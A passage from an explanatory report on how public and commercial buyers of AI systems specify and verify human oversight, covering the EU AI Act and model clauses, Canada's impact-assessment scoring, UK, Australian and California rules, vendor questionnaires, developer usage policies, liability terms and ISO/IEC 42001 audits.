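These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that they will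 apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products.

The delay matters less to buyers than to regulators. A public body that signs a four-year contract in December 2026 for a stand-alone system will have to comply with Article 26 for about three of those years. If it leaves oversight out of the contract, it may have to pay the supplier for changes later, when it has less bargaining power.

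### What the EU model clauses require

Public buyers in the EU can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their contracts. The clauses are dated February 2025 and came out on 5 March. They are a voluntary working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* explains that they form an annex to a contract and cannot replace one.

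Article 7 of the clauses covers human oversight and repeats much of the AI Act's Article 14. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and, before delivery, build in measures that let them do the same five things as under the Act. The buyer can easily check some of these when the system arrives, for example by pressing the stop button to see whether the system halts "in a safe state", or by rejecting a recommendation to see whether the rejection holds. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to check, because a supplier could display a warning at every login that reviewers would probably stop reading within a week.

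Article 7 assigns the buyer no tasks, and part of the text appears to be missing. Its third paragraph states that the parties shall ensure oversight through "either one or both of the following types of measures", but it lists no types. In the AI Act, almost the same words introduce the measures the provider builds in and those it leaves to the deployer. The clauses go straight on to what the supplier must build and omit the deployer's measures.

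A buyer with its own reviewers will still have duties under Article 26 of the Act once that article applies, so the omission matters more where the supplier employs the reviewers. In the claims example, Article 7 would require the claims company to deliver a system that people can oversee, but not to employ enough people to oversee it. The agency could fix this by adding a sentence that states who reviews the recommendations and how many cases each person may handle in a day.

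### What the clauses leave blank

That sentence would most obviously go in Annex F, which is for "measures to ensure human oversight". The annex contains a single instruction to describe the technical and organisational measures that the supplier will take, with no example, list of options or suggested figure. The paragraph of Article 7 that makes Annex F binding is optional, so a buyer can delete it and still have a contract that looks complete but has no specific oversight measures. Annex G, on the required accuracy, gives equally little guidance. Annex H, on robustness and cybersecurity, does name several kinds of attack that the supplier may need to guard against.

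Some other articles could do more for oversight than Article 7. Article 2 requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and to do so in the buyer's own environment if the buyer requests it. The tests must establish whether the supplier's measures against risk are effective. Since human oversight is one way of reducing risk, a buyer could argue that its reviewers should take part in the tests, although this is not in the clauses. A buyer would be safer writing a seeded-error test into Annex F.

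The supplier's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed, and the instructions for use must describe those measures. The supplier must also keep the system's logs and hand them over when the contract ends. Real-time access to the logs is optional. A buyer that omits this option would have to use its general right to compliance information to find out, before the contract ends, how often reviewers reject recommendations.

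The audit terms in Article 20 are the strongest part. The buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year or after a substantial modification, and can hire an independent auditor. The supplier must let the auditor interview its staff and visit its premises. If the auditor finds a failure, the buyer sets a reasonable period for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer pays the auditor and normally compensates the supplier for its costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. The buyer may also publish the conclusions, which a supplier with other public customers will want to avoid.

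However, an auditor can check only what the contract requires. If Annex F is blank, the auditor can confirm that the stop button works and that the manual has a chapter on oversight, but cannot treat it as a breach by the supplier if reviewers miss most of the errors.

### The high-risk and light versions

The Commission also publishes a light version for AI that is not high-risk. In the Finnish text, *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), the oversight article is nearly identical to the one for high-risk systems. It includes the same five abilities and optional annex, and omits the same list.

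In other areas, the high-risk version places more duties on the supplier. Unlike the light version, it requires a documented quality management system and a conformity assessment, in which the supplier checks for itself that the system meets the clauses. But only the light version requires the supplier to help the buyer assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions to the people affected. Both duties are optional in the high-risk version, possibly because the AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties on these matters. Deployers will still need the supplier's information to fulfil these, so buyers of high-risk AI should keep both optional clauses.

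### An empty shell or a useful template?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has criticised the clauses since the first version appeared in 2023. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls the March 2025 update "really minor" and the result little more than a skeleton of things to think about. He called the 2023 version "primarily an empty regulatory shell". He acknowledged that the oversight article usefully describes the minimum, but objected that it leaves the detail to a blank annex.

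The clauses leave details to be filled in, and Sanchez-Graells argues that a buyer without much expertise will probably refer to a technical standard, negotiate the details with the vendor, or ask bidders to propose them. In each case somebody other than the buyer sets the rules, and the vendor can make sure that it is comfortable with them. A highly skilled buyer could write a demanding annex, but would probably have drafted good terms without the clauses. Sanchez-Graells also warns that buyers may become complacent, believing that attaching the clauses has dealt with the problem.

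He also worries that buyers might choose the light version to avoid heavier duties. In 2023 he noted that it had no default terms on quality management, conformity assessment, corrective action, registration or audit. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because the 2025 light version requires the supplier to correct a system that breaches the clauses and to provide information showing compliance.

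Commercial lawyers and privacy professionals are more positive about the clauses. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes the two versions as "a library of clauses" and recommends them to private companies as a blueprint for managing risk. *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, calls them a "helpful reference point" for public and private buyers. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* says that using recognised terms may reduce a company's exposure to litigation.

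The two sides are partly talking about different things. A small town that would otherwise sign the vendor's standard terms gains a right to audit, a right to have the system tested in its own offices and a clear way to declare the supplier in default. Sanchez-Graells gives these real advantages little credit, but he is right about human oversight. Even nominal oversight can reduce a company's risk of litigation, and a template does not help a buyer much if it leaves out the most difficult part.

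Sanchez-Graells thinks the clauses need a library of well-developed options for each annex, which he expects to require significant investment. The Commission could start by completing an Annex F for benefit claims that includes a maximum workload and a test for reviewers, and let buyers adjust the figures. His more ambitious proposal is an independent authority to license AI purchases and certify the standards behind them. The authority would relieve inexperienced buyers of a task they cannot do well, but it would slow every purchase.

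### One system through Canada's scoring

Canada's federal government scores each system to determine how much human involvement it needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that departments develop or buy to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The department completes a questionnaire for each system, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels.

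Under the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions "without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, a person must intervene at specific points in the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The EDPS checklist similarly accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only give an officer a recommendation, score or summary, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. The directive covers pilots too, if their outputs help decide real cases. A Canadian department that bought the AI in the claims example would therefore have to score it.

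The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data and the decision's effects on people account for 107 of those points. If the claims system scored a hypothetical 90 points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, it would fall in Level III (51 to 75 per cent), and a person would have to make the final decision on each claim.

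The department then answers 41 questions about its safeguards, worth up to 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 62 points (80 per cent), it can deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. The score of 90 then falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, so the directive no longer requires a person to take part in the decision.

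The same would happen to any system with a risk score between 87 and 99 points. At Level II, the department must give employees documentation about the system, but it no longer has to make them complete training courses or needs its deputy head's approval to run the system. Qualified experts must still review the system, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms for Levels II to IV.

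The deduction gives departments a reason to invest in safeguards, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per case might add little if the data is good and the appeals process works. But a department can have audit trails and a privacy assessment without knowing how many of its decisions are wrong. It would be more sensible to let a department remove the human decision-maker only after it has measured the system's errors with and without one.

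Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score. For questions about risk, a department that knows less about its system can therefore end up with a lower impact level. The department completes the questionnaire itself, but it must do so once during design and again before launch, and publish the final results, so outsiders can at least look for implausible answers.

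Even at Level III, the directive does not set a workload or a minimum time per case. A person who approves every recommendation still formally makes the final decision. The training is meant to enable employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system, but at Level III the department only has to ensure that they complete the courses. At Level IV the courses recur and the department must have a way to verify completion, but this does not test whether employees can spot an error.

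The directive is more useful on access. A department that buys proprietary software must keep the government's right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires this, and the right to authorise outside reviewers. If the department breaches the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. The supplier's liability depends on what the department put in the contract.

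### Reviewers in UK and Australian guidance

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so many of its requirements for human oversight come from data protection law. Stricter rules apply to significant decisions that organisations make without meaningful human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent" and not a formality.

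The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a recruitment example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A recruiter who considers every candidate's score, profile and answers, and who can also consult the CVs, is meaningfully involved, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". If a hiring tool shows recruiters only the top 20 candidates, they cannot review the rejections, so the buyer should require access to the full list and the evidence behind each score.

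Organisations have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role because meaningful human involvement takes them outside the stricter rules. The US definition of high-impact AI creates a similar incentive. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering systems with and without a human reviewer. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed restrictions on automated decisions, and the regulator published draft guidance on it on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

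Guidance for UK government buyers is less specific about reviewers. One of the ten principles in the government's 2025 AI Playbook is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". A procurement policy note from the same year, PPN 017, includes sample questions for bidders about whether they used AI to write their bid or will use it to deliver the service. The answers can reveal AI use that the buyer would not otherwise know about, but they do not establish that anyone competent will check the AI's output.

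In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency publishes AI model clauses that federal buyers can add to their contracts. The clauses cover both purchases of AI systems and services in which the seller uses AI, as Deloitte did for a government report that it later had to correct. Australia's 2019 AI Ethics Principles state that "human oversight of AI systems should be enabled". An override button would arguably be enough to enable oversight. Federal policy requires agencies to designate officials accountable for the agency's use of AI, but these officials may never see an individual case. As in the UK, a buyer that wants a particular workload or catch rate has to write it into the contract.

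### California's vendor certification

California wants to use its purchasing power to influence AI companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 March, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for vendors. Vendors would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights and liberties.

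The order does not mention human reviewers. The closest it comes is listing "human autonomy" among the civil liberties that vendors' technology should not violate. Requiring an explanation is better than requiring only a signature, because a buyer can compare the explanation with the product. However, a vendor could describe an excellent policy on bias without showing that anyone using its product can detect a biased decision.

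The order is also "legally modest", according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026), because it requires only recommendations that the state may later adopt. It creates no enforceable rights, and Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. A separate provision gives California some independence from the federal government by having the state's chief information security officer review new federal supply-chain risk designations. If one seems improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company.

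The 120 days ended on 28 July 2026. NationGraph's *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* counted nine AI tenders in California in the 30 days to 27 August, against a monthly average of 2.8, and attributed the rise to new certification standards. This explanation is doubtful because the order set a deadline for recommendations to the governor, not finished standards, and NationGraph does not quote any standards. The order is also addressed to state agencies, while several of the buyers NationGraph lists, such as San Diego's police department, are local bodies.

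California's experience with self-reporting is a reason to be cautious about attestations. State agencies must report their high-risk automated systems every year. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they found six such systems in 2026, after reporting none the year before even though they were already using some of the six. Agencies that fail to notice their own systems are not well placed to check a vendor's account of its safeguards.

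In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). If the state adopts a vendor certification, it could require one of these auditors to check the vendor's statement. The assessment would also have to cover the people who use the system if the state wanted to learn anything about human oversight.

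### How the rules compare

| Rule or guidance | Who must oversee | Evidence required | Is effectiveness tested? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applicable) | People whom the deployer assigns | The provider's documentation and the deployer's logs | No required test of reviewers | Fines for companies; each member state decides how far they apply to public bodies |
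| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Nobody named, unless the buyer adds this | Technical documentation, instructions for use and compliance information on request | The supplier tests the system; reviewers take part only if the buyer adds this | A period to fix the problem, then default |
| EU model clauses, light version | Nobody named, unless the buyer adds this | Much the same documents, but no quality management system | As in the high-risk version | A duty to correct the system |
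| Canada's directive (2023 text) | A person who makes the final decision, at Levels III and IV only | A published impact assessment | Departments test for bias and monitor outcomes; no required test of reviewers | Measures against the department under the Financial Administration Act |
| UK data protection law and guidance | Someone meaningfully involved, if the organisation wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions | Enough to show that the involvement is meaningful | No set test | Enforcement by the regulator, including fines |
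| Australian guidance and model clauses | Accountable officials for the agency's use of AI; reviewers if the contract requires them | Whatever the contract specifies | Only if the contract requires it | Remedies under the contract |
| California's order N-5-26 | Nobody named | A vendor's attestation and explanation, if the state adopts the certification | No | No enforceable rights under the order |

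## Vendor questionnaires and commercial contract terms

Public purchasing rules leave many details of oversight to the contract, so buyers have to find out what oversight a supplier offers. Many use a vendor questionnaire, but a supplier can truthfully answer yes to "Is there human review of AI outputs?" even if its reviewers catch almost no errors.

### From the question to the file

If the agency in the claims example asked the claims company this question, the company could truthfully answer yes, because its three reviewers check every recommendation.

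A vendor may have written its answers before a customer asks for them. American colleges and universities share a standard workbook for vendors, known as HECVAT. Its publisher, EDUCAUSE, tells vendors in *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* that they can share one completed file with any number of customers, because it describes the product and not a particular college. The University of Massachusetts advises vendors to have a completed copy ready before it requests one. According to the software company Rocketdocs, most of the evidence behind a vendor's answers to other common questionnaires can be reused for HECVAT.

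Reusing an answer makes less sense for human review than for encryption. A vendor can encrypt data the same way for every customer, but the same software might have twenty reviewers at one customer and one at another.

Vendors can also get help with the wording. Wolfia sells AI drafting of questionnaire answers, and its *What human review exists for AI-generated outputs?* (2026) advises vendors to define the review workflow, who is responsible for it and when a person must sign off. This is good advice for a vendor that has such a workflow, but a vendor without one could use it to write an equally convincing answer. HECVAT Pro will complete the whole form, and its *HECVAT Assessment Services* advertises a 95 per cent acceptance rate on first submission. Even if that figure is right, a university can accept a form without finding out whether it is accurate.

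The buyer then scores the answer by checking whether it matches the "compliant response" that volunteers have chosen for each HECVAT question. EDUCAUSE advises reviewers to skim all the answers first, and to read the vendor's additional information when an answer does not match. Reviewers will therefore look closely at a vendor that answers no because its staff check only large claims, but they may skip the explanation of a vendor that answers yes.

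A university can change which response counts as compliant, give a question more weight or mark it as non-negotiable, but one answer still has little effect on the total score. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from a company that sells assessment software, counts 321 questions, 32 of them about AI. EDUCAUSE notes that many institutions read the score like an academic grade. An earlier version of the workbook, 3.05, corrected a fault that had let unselected questions add to the overall score, according to SaltyCloud.

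Finally, the buyer files the form. At the University of Massachusetts, a contract request for an AI product must include a completed HECVAT (UMass, 2026). Completed forms can go out of date quickly. EDUCAUSE closed its shared index of them in July 2025 because many had become outdated (EDUCAUSE, *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*). The University of Memphis asks for an executive's attestation that the answers are accurate and complete, and for a reassessment every year or after a material change. If the claims company loses two of its three reviewers in March, reassessment after a material change is more useful than the annual one, provided the company regards the loss as a material change.

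The table follows the claims company's answer through these stages. The details are invented.

| Stage | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work | 1,200 recommendations, three reviewers, 72 seconds per case | The share of errors caught, which nobody has measured |
| Stored answer | "Yes. Trained staff review every recommendation." | The number of reviewers and the time they have |
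| Score | One compliant answer among several hundred | Who employs the reviewers and what they look at |
| File | A total score and a date | Anything that has changed since |

The most important number is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the company has never measured it. A better question on the form could get the company to report how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on each case, but not how many errors they catch.

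Nobody in the example has checked the answer against the reviewers' work. A buyer could check it, as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales does when it evaluates accounting software. According to ICAEW (2026), a product specialist from the vendor completes a detailed questionnaire, and the institute's technical manager then goes through the running software with the vendor's staff to confirm the answers. One assessor can do this for many buyers. A similar check on human oversight would have to include the reviewers as well as the software.

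### What the questionnaires ask about oversight

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly state and local public bodies in the US, publishes the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which San José and others use. Vendors must explain how they monitor the tool and whether outputs can "be overwritten by a human". The overwriting requirement concerns capability, so an override button would satisfy it, and the coalition requests no evidence for it. By contrast, it asks whether the agency can see studies of bias and accuracy, including their methods and results.

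Another of the coalition's questions, about what kinds of errors the system can make and what conditions make them more likely, may be more useful for oversight. A buyer could give the vendor's answer to its reviewers as a list of things to look for, or use it to choose which errors to plant in a seeded-error test.

HECVAT goes further than an override button. SaltyCloud's guide lists "human-in-the-loop controls for sensitive or high-impact downstream actions" among the subjects it covers. According to HECVAT Pro's *Human Oversight for AI Actions*, the relevant question asks whether a person must approve the AI's actions before the system carries them out, and it has the highest importance rating. Prior approval is a process requirement, although software can enforce it by blocking an action until someone approves it. HECVAT Pro also warns vendors against "token human review", in which staff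 approve everything, but a vendor with that arrangement could still answer yes to the question.

SaltyCloud places this item among the questions for large language models and lists nothing similar for other machine learning, so a vendor whose product scores claims with an older statistical model might never reach it. HECVAT also covers whether the vendor can switch off the AI features quickly and whether staff in oversight roles have had training in responsible AI. Vendors have to explain their answers whether they answer yes or no, so the free text may include details about the review.

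The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its current AI questionnaire in June 2026. It accompanies a set of 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The sample question in the alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", which a vendor can answer yes to whether or not the review improves the policies. However, vendors also have a section to justify their answers and supply evidence. This improves on a set of "yes/no" questions alone, which is how the alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) describes its questionnaire. As evidence of human review, a vendor could offer a written policy, a log export or test results, but only the test results would help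 a buyer judge whether the review works.

Shared Assessments publishes the Standard Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, which buyers in many industries use. The 2026 edition links its AI questions to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Mitratech, which licenses the questionnaire, presents this in *SIG 2026* as a way to question vendors on "their internal AI governance controls". Such questions mostly express process requirements. Buyers can choose a Lite, Core or Detail version to suit the risk, but the Lite version would be too brief for a system that decides benefit claims.

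Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) contains more demanding questions about human review than GovAI's, and includes a weak and a strong sample answer to each. In the weak answer about how people are involved, the vendor promises "a human-in-the-loop approach where staff oversee the AI". The strong answer describes an email tool whose "Send" button stays disabled until someone edits the draft and ticks a box marked "Reviewed", with supervisors auditing 10 per cent of the emails each month. Purdue also asks vendors for the frequency or ratio of human interventions and a named owner for every safeguard.

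The strong answer is much easier to verify, but it still does not show that the review is effective. A hurried employee could add a comma, tick the box and send the email. Supervisors might catch this in their audit if they look for errors and not just for ticks.

Purdue's sample answer about overrides comes closest to an outcome requirement. In it, users flag inaccurate or harmful responses, and the system pauses automatically if the error rate exceeds 5 per cent in a week. If that rate depends on what users flag, however, inattentive users will keep it low, and the system would be most likely to pause where users review responses well. A buyer could avoid this by estimating the error rate from a sample of responses that someone else has checked.

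Other buyers leave much more to the vendor. The University of Memphis lists "human-in-the-loop" with bias testing, explainability and changes to the model, and provides one box for the response. In its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union provides columns for yes, no and not applicable, but tells vendors to indicate what evidence supports their answers and to assess whether their controls are adequate and effective before they respond. The vendor therefore assesses its own oversight first, and the buyer has only that assessment to rely on unless it asks to see the evidence.

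### How much the answers reveal

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much useful information they contained. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on evaluation and testing. Of the 21 that reported no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some vendors gave a number but not the data behind it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

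One vendor wrote that it managed bias "by a mandatory human review process". A buyer could probably do little with this answer except ask more questions, such as who reviews the outputs and whether they see enough cases to notice that one group is faring worse than another. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time could handle each one conscientiously and never notice a pattern of bias.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the thin answers. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treat them as advertising. Others worry that competitors will learn their methods through public records requests. Many vendors build on another company's model and do not know how it was trained. This last reason does not explain thin answers about human review, because a vendor knows whether it employs reviewers and how many cases they handle.

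The coalition's reviews focus mainly on whether a FactSheet is complete, so they do not make up for vague answers. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify a product's quality based on a FactSheet alone.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. A vendor with poor reviewers might outscore one with excellent reviewers by writing more about them. The vendors sampled had also chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so others may well disclose less. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of vendors' answers about human review with the errors their reviewers catch.

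Security requirements offer an imperfect comparison with promises of human oversight. In 2019, the US Defense Department's inspector general examined a small number of contractors that had agreed to follow security requirements for sensitive information, and found that they did not follow them consistently. Some had not enforced strong passwords or multifactor authentication. The audit was too small to give a general failure rate, but a technician can check these settings in minutes. A promise that reviewers use independent judgement is harder to verify, so there is little reason to expect vendors to keep it more reliably.

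### AI that writes and grades the answers

Vendors now use AI to complete questionnaires. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing supplier risk, offers a tool that drafts answers from a vendor's documents and cites the file, page and passage for each one. A user must review and accept every answer before the vendor submits it. ProcessUnity says this "ensures that each control response is validated by a human".

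That conclusion has the same weakness as the vendor's answer about human review. An employee with 300 drafted answers and a deadline may accept most of them without opening the sources. The citations make a proper check much quicker, and the cited answers may be better than those an employee would write from memory. But a citation only shows that a document contains the claim. The tool can accurately quote a company policy that trained staff review every recommendation, even if the staff stopped doing so last year.

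Buyers have started to use AI as well. EDUCAUSE held a webinar in August 2026 on using it to summarise HECVAT answers, find gaps and suggest further questions. In its description of *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), EDUCAUSE acknowledges that some professionals question AI's reliability. Suggesting questions is probably the most promising use, because a model can easily detect when a vendor has not mentioned who reviews the outputs. Letting the model award the score is riskier. If one model writes the answer and another grades it, the vendor may score well for a fluent description, and neither model has any information about the reviewers beyond what the vendor wrote.

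### Why buyers still use them

Questionnaires are a cheap way to check vendors. EDUCAUSE provides the HECVAT questionnaire free to colleges and their vendors, so a small college can use questions written by specialists elsewhere. SaltyCloud reports that 63 per cent of institutions have no formal process for managing the risks of outside suppliers. Without a questionnaire, these institutions may not check suppliers at all.

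Standard questions also let a buyer compare several vendors, at least on whether a feature exists. They can exclude badly prepared vendors, since a company that cannot say who reviews its AI's outputs probably has not thought much about it. This filter will work less well over time because every vendor can learn the expected answer. It also favours large companies with dedicated staff to answer questionnaires, though their oversight is not necessarily better.

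Kuehnert and colleagues also see a benefit in how a questionnaire can begin a conversation. An agency employee told them that one vendor gave imperfect but honest answers because it felt safe in the relationship and did not expect a "gotcha". Scoring can discourage this honesty. A vendor that admits its reviewers miss a fifth of planted errors gives the buyer valuable information, but if the buyer deducts points for the admission, future vendors will learn to withhold similar results.

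A buyer can hold the vendor to its questionnaire answers by writing them into the contract. A completed form may not be binding on its own, because many commercial contracts contain an entire-agreement clause, under which the written contract replaces earlier statements. A buyer that relied on the promise of trained reviewers might then have to argue that the vendor misled it, which is harder than pointing to a broken term. Attaching the questionnaire to the contract largely solves this problem, but only for answers specific enough to breach. A statement such as "We maintain appropriate human oversight" would be difficult to enforce even if it were in the contract.

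Some public bodies make it easier to turn a vendor's answers into contract terms. The GovAI Coalition has a separate template of contractor requirements that covers human oversight. In Virginia, agency staff complete the state's vendor assessment themselves. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* involves the procurement officer and, where an outside system affects citizens, the agency's lawyers. The people who will draft the contract therefore see what the vendor has said about its product.

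The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* suggests contract terms for police forces, courts and similar agencies. The terms require that operators can override the system's recommendations and that the vendor documents how it will support human oversight. They also require new validation after updates and let the agency refuse an update that changes the risk. Like the questionnaires, these terms mostly cover capabilities and documents, but an agency could make a catch rate part of the validation.

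### When the developer requires the reviewer

Developers of large AI models also require human review through the usage policies they set for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without "human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a "qualified professional" in the field to review output for high-risk uses, such as legal advice, healthcare and insurance claims, before it became final. The customer also had to disclose that it was using AI. These conditions applied to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Developers revise their policies often, so a buyer should check which version its supplier has accepted and whether later changes apply automatically.

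Both policies imposed process requirements but set no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate. In the claims example, the company could cite its three reviewers and their qualifications, and the developer would have little basis for objecting.

The developer would also struggle to find out whether the reviews had stopped. It can see the requests that the claims company sends to its model, but not whether anyone reads the responses. If it discovered a breach, it could suspend the company's access. This is a severe penalty, and claimants would suffer too if payments stopped while the company looked for another model.

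A requirement for human review can pass from one company to the next without anyone checking that it is met. For example, an agency asks a claims company whether there is human review, and the company asks its AI developer the same question. The developer answers yes, because its policy obliges customers to provide it, and the company copies that answer into its own questionnaire. Each answer is defensible, yet no one in the chain has promised to employ a reviewer. A buyer can prevent this by asking for the reviewer's employer and job title.

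Liability terms determine who pays when the review fails. In their 2025 commercial terms, both OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for evaluating outputs, including through human review where appropriate. Both also limited their liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If the claims company pays a developer $200,000 a year and wrongly refuses $3 million in benefits, it could recover only a small part of the loss from the developer, even if it proved that the model caused the error.

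Developers have a reasonable case for these terms, because they cannot know how every customer will use a general-purpose model, and the customer is better placed to check an individual claim. The case is weaker when the customer has no realistic way to detect an error, for example when the model invents a medical finding and the reviewer cannot see the original certificate. Human review then does more to shift blame than to reduce risk.

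Buyers often want the vendor to bear liability instead. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to make the vendor accept liability for system errors and compensate the agency for any civil rights violations the system causes. A small vendor may then owe its public customer far more than it can recover from the developer. It might buy insurance, raise its price or decline to bid, and a vendor with few assets might sign and hope that no claim arises. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic expectations about matters such as accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

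Dividing liability according to what each party controls would be fairer. The vendor could be liable if the system makes more errors than the vendor promised, and whoever employs the reviewers could be liable for errors that a competent reviewer with enough time would have caught. The parties would need to know how many errors the system makes and how many a competent reviewer can catch, and they can't learn either from a questionnaire that records only "yes".

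## Standards, certificates and audits

A buyer that does not want to rely on a vendor's own answers can ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. Both come from outsiders who have examined the vendor's records and often interviewed its staff. The vendor usually pays for this work and shows the result to all its customers. How much a buyer can learn about human oversight depends on what the auditor had to check.

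### What an auditor examines

To auditors, a "control" is any arrangement meant to prevent or detect a problem, so a human review step is one. An auditor can examine whether a control is well designed, whether it operated over a period, and whether it achieves its purpose.

At the claims company, the control's design is a written procedure that requires a trained reviewer to examine every recommendation before the decision goes out. The auditor checks the sign-off log to see whether the control operated. These invented entries cover one reviewer's morning.

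| Claim | AI recommendation | Opened | Signed off | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Pay | 9:00:05 | 9:01:12 | Accepted |
| 0418 | Stop payment from 3 May | 9:01:16 | 9:02:24 | Accepted |
| 0419 | Refuse | 9:02:29 | 9:03:38 | Accepted |

The company produces about 24,000 such entries a month. The auditor picks 40 at random, finds that a trained reviewer signed off each one before the decision went out, and correctly concludes that the control operated. Claim 0418 appears in the log like any other completed review, but its medical certificate runs until 31 May, so the reviewer accepted a mistake that costs the claimant four weeks of benefit.

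The auditor could find the mistake only by opening the certificate and deciding the claim again, which auditors call reperformance. This takes someone who understands sickness claims, and a small sample may still reveal little. If 2 per cent of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a sample of 40 has about a 45 per cent chance of containing none (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). To find 50 wrong recommendations and see how many the reviewers had caught, the auditor would have to decide about 2,500 claims again, which is much more work than planting errors.

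The phrase "operated effectively" in an audit report can mislead buyers. It means that a control met the aim set for it. If the aim is for a trained person to sign off every recommendation, a log of sign-offs is good evidence. The log is almost useless for showing that reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong recommendations, so an auditor checking that aim needs a test result.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

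ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The first edition came out in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). Under the standard, an organisation identifies its AI risks and then selects controls to deal with them. The standard's main list has 38 controls, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. An organisation can leave some out if it justifies this in its statement of applicability, so two certified vendors may have different controls.

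None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 has human oversight in its title. NIST, the US standards agency, compared its own AI framework with the final draft of the standard. It matched its item "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" to the parts on responsible design and development, technical documentation, and information for users. It matched a related item, on who oversees AI, to clauses on staff competence, human resources and objectives for responsible use. A company could produce documents for all of these without testing any of its reviewers.

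Some compliance firms interpret the standard more strictly. In *A.9.2 Processes for Responsible Use of AI Systems*, ISMS.online tells companies to map where people approve, halt or escalate outputs, and to name individuals with documented power to override or pause the AI. This is sensible advice, but it is a vendor's interpretation, not the standard's wording. The claims company could follow it by writing down its three reviewers' names and powers.

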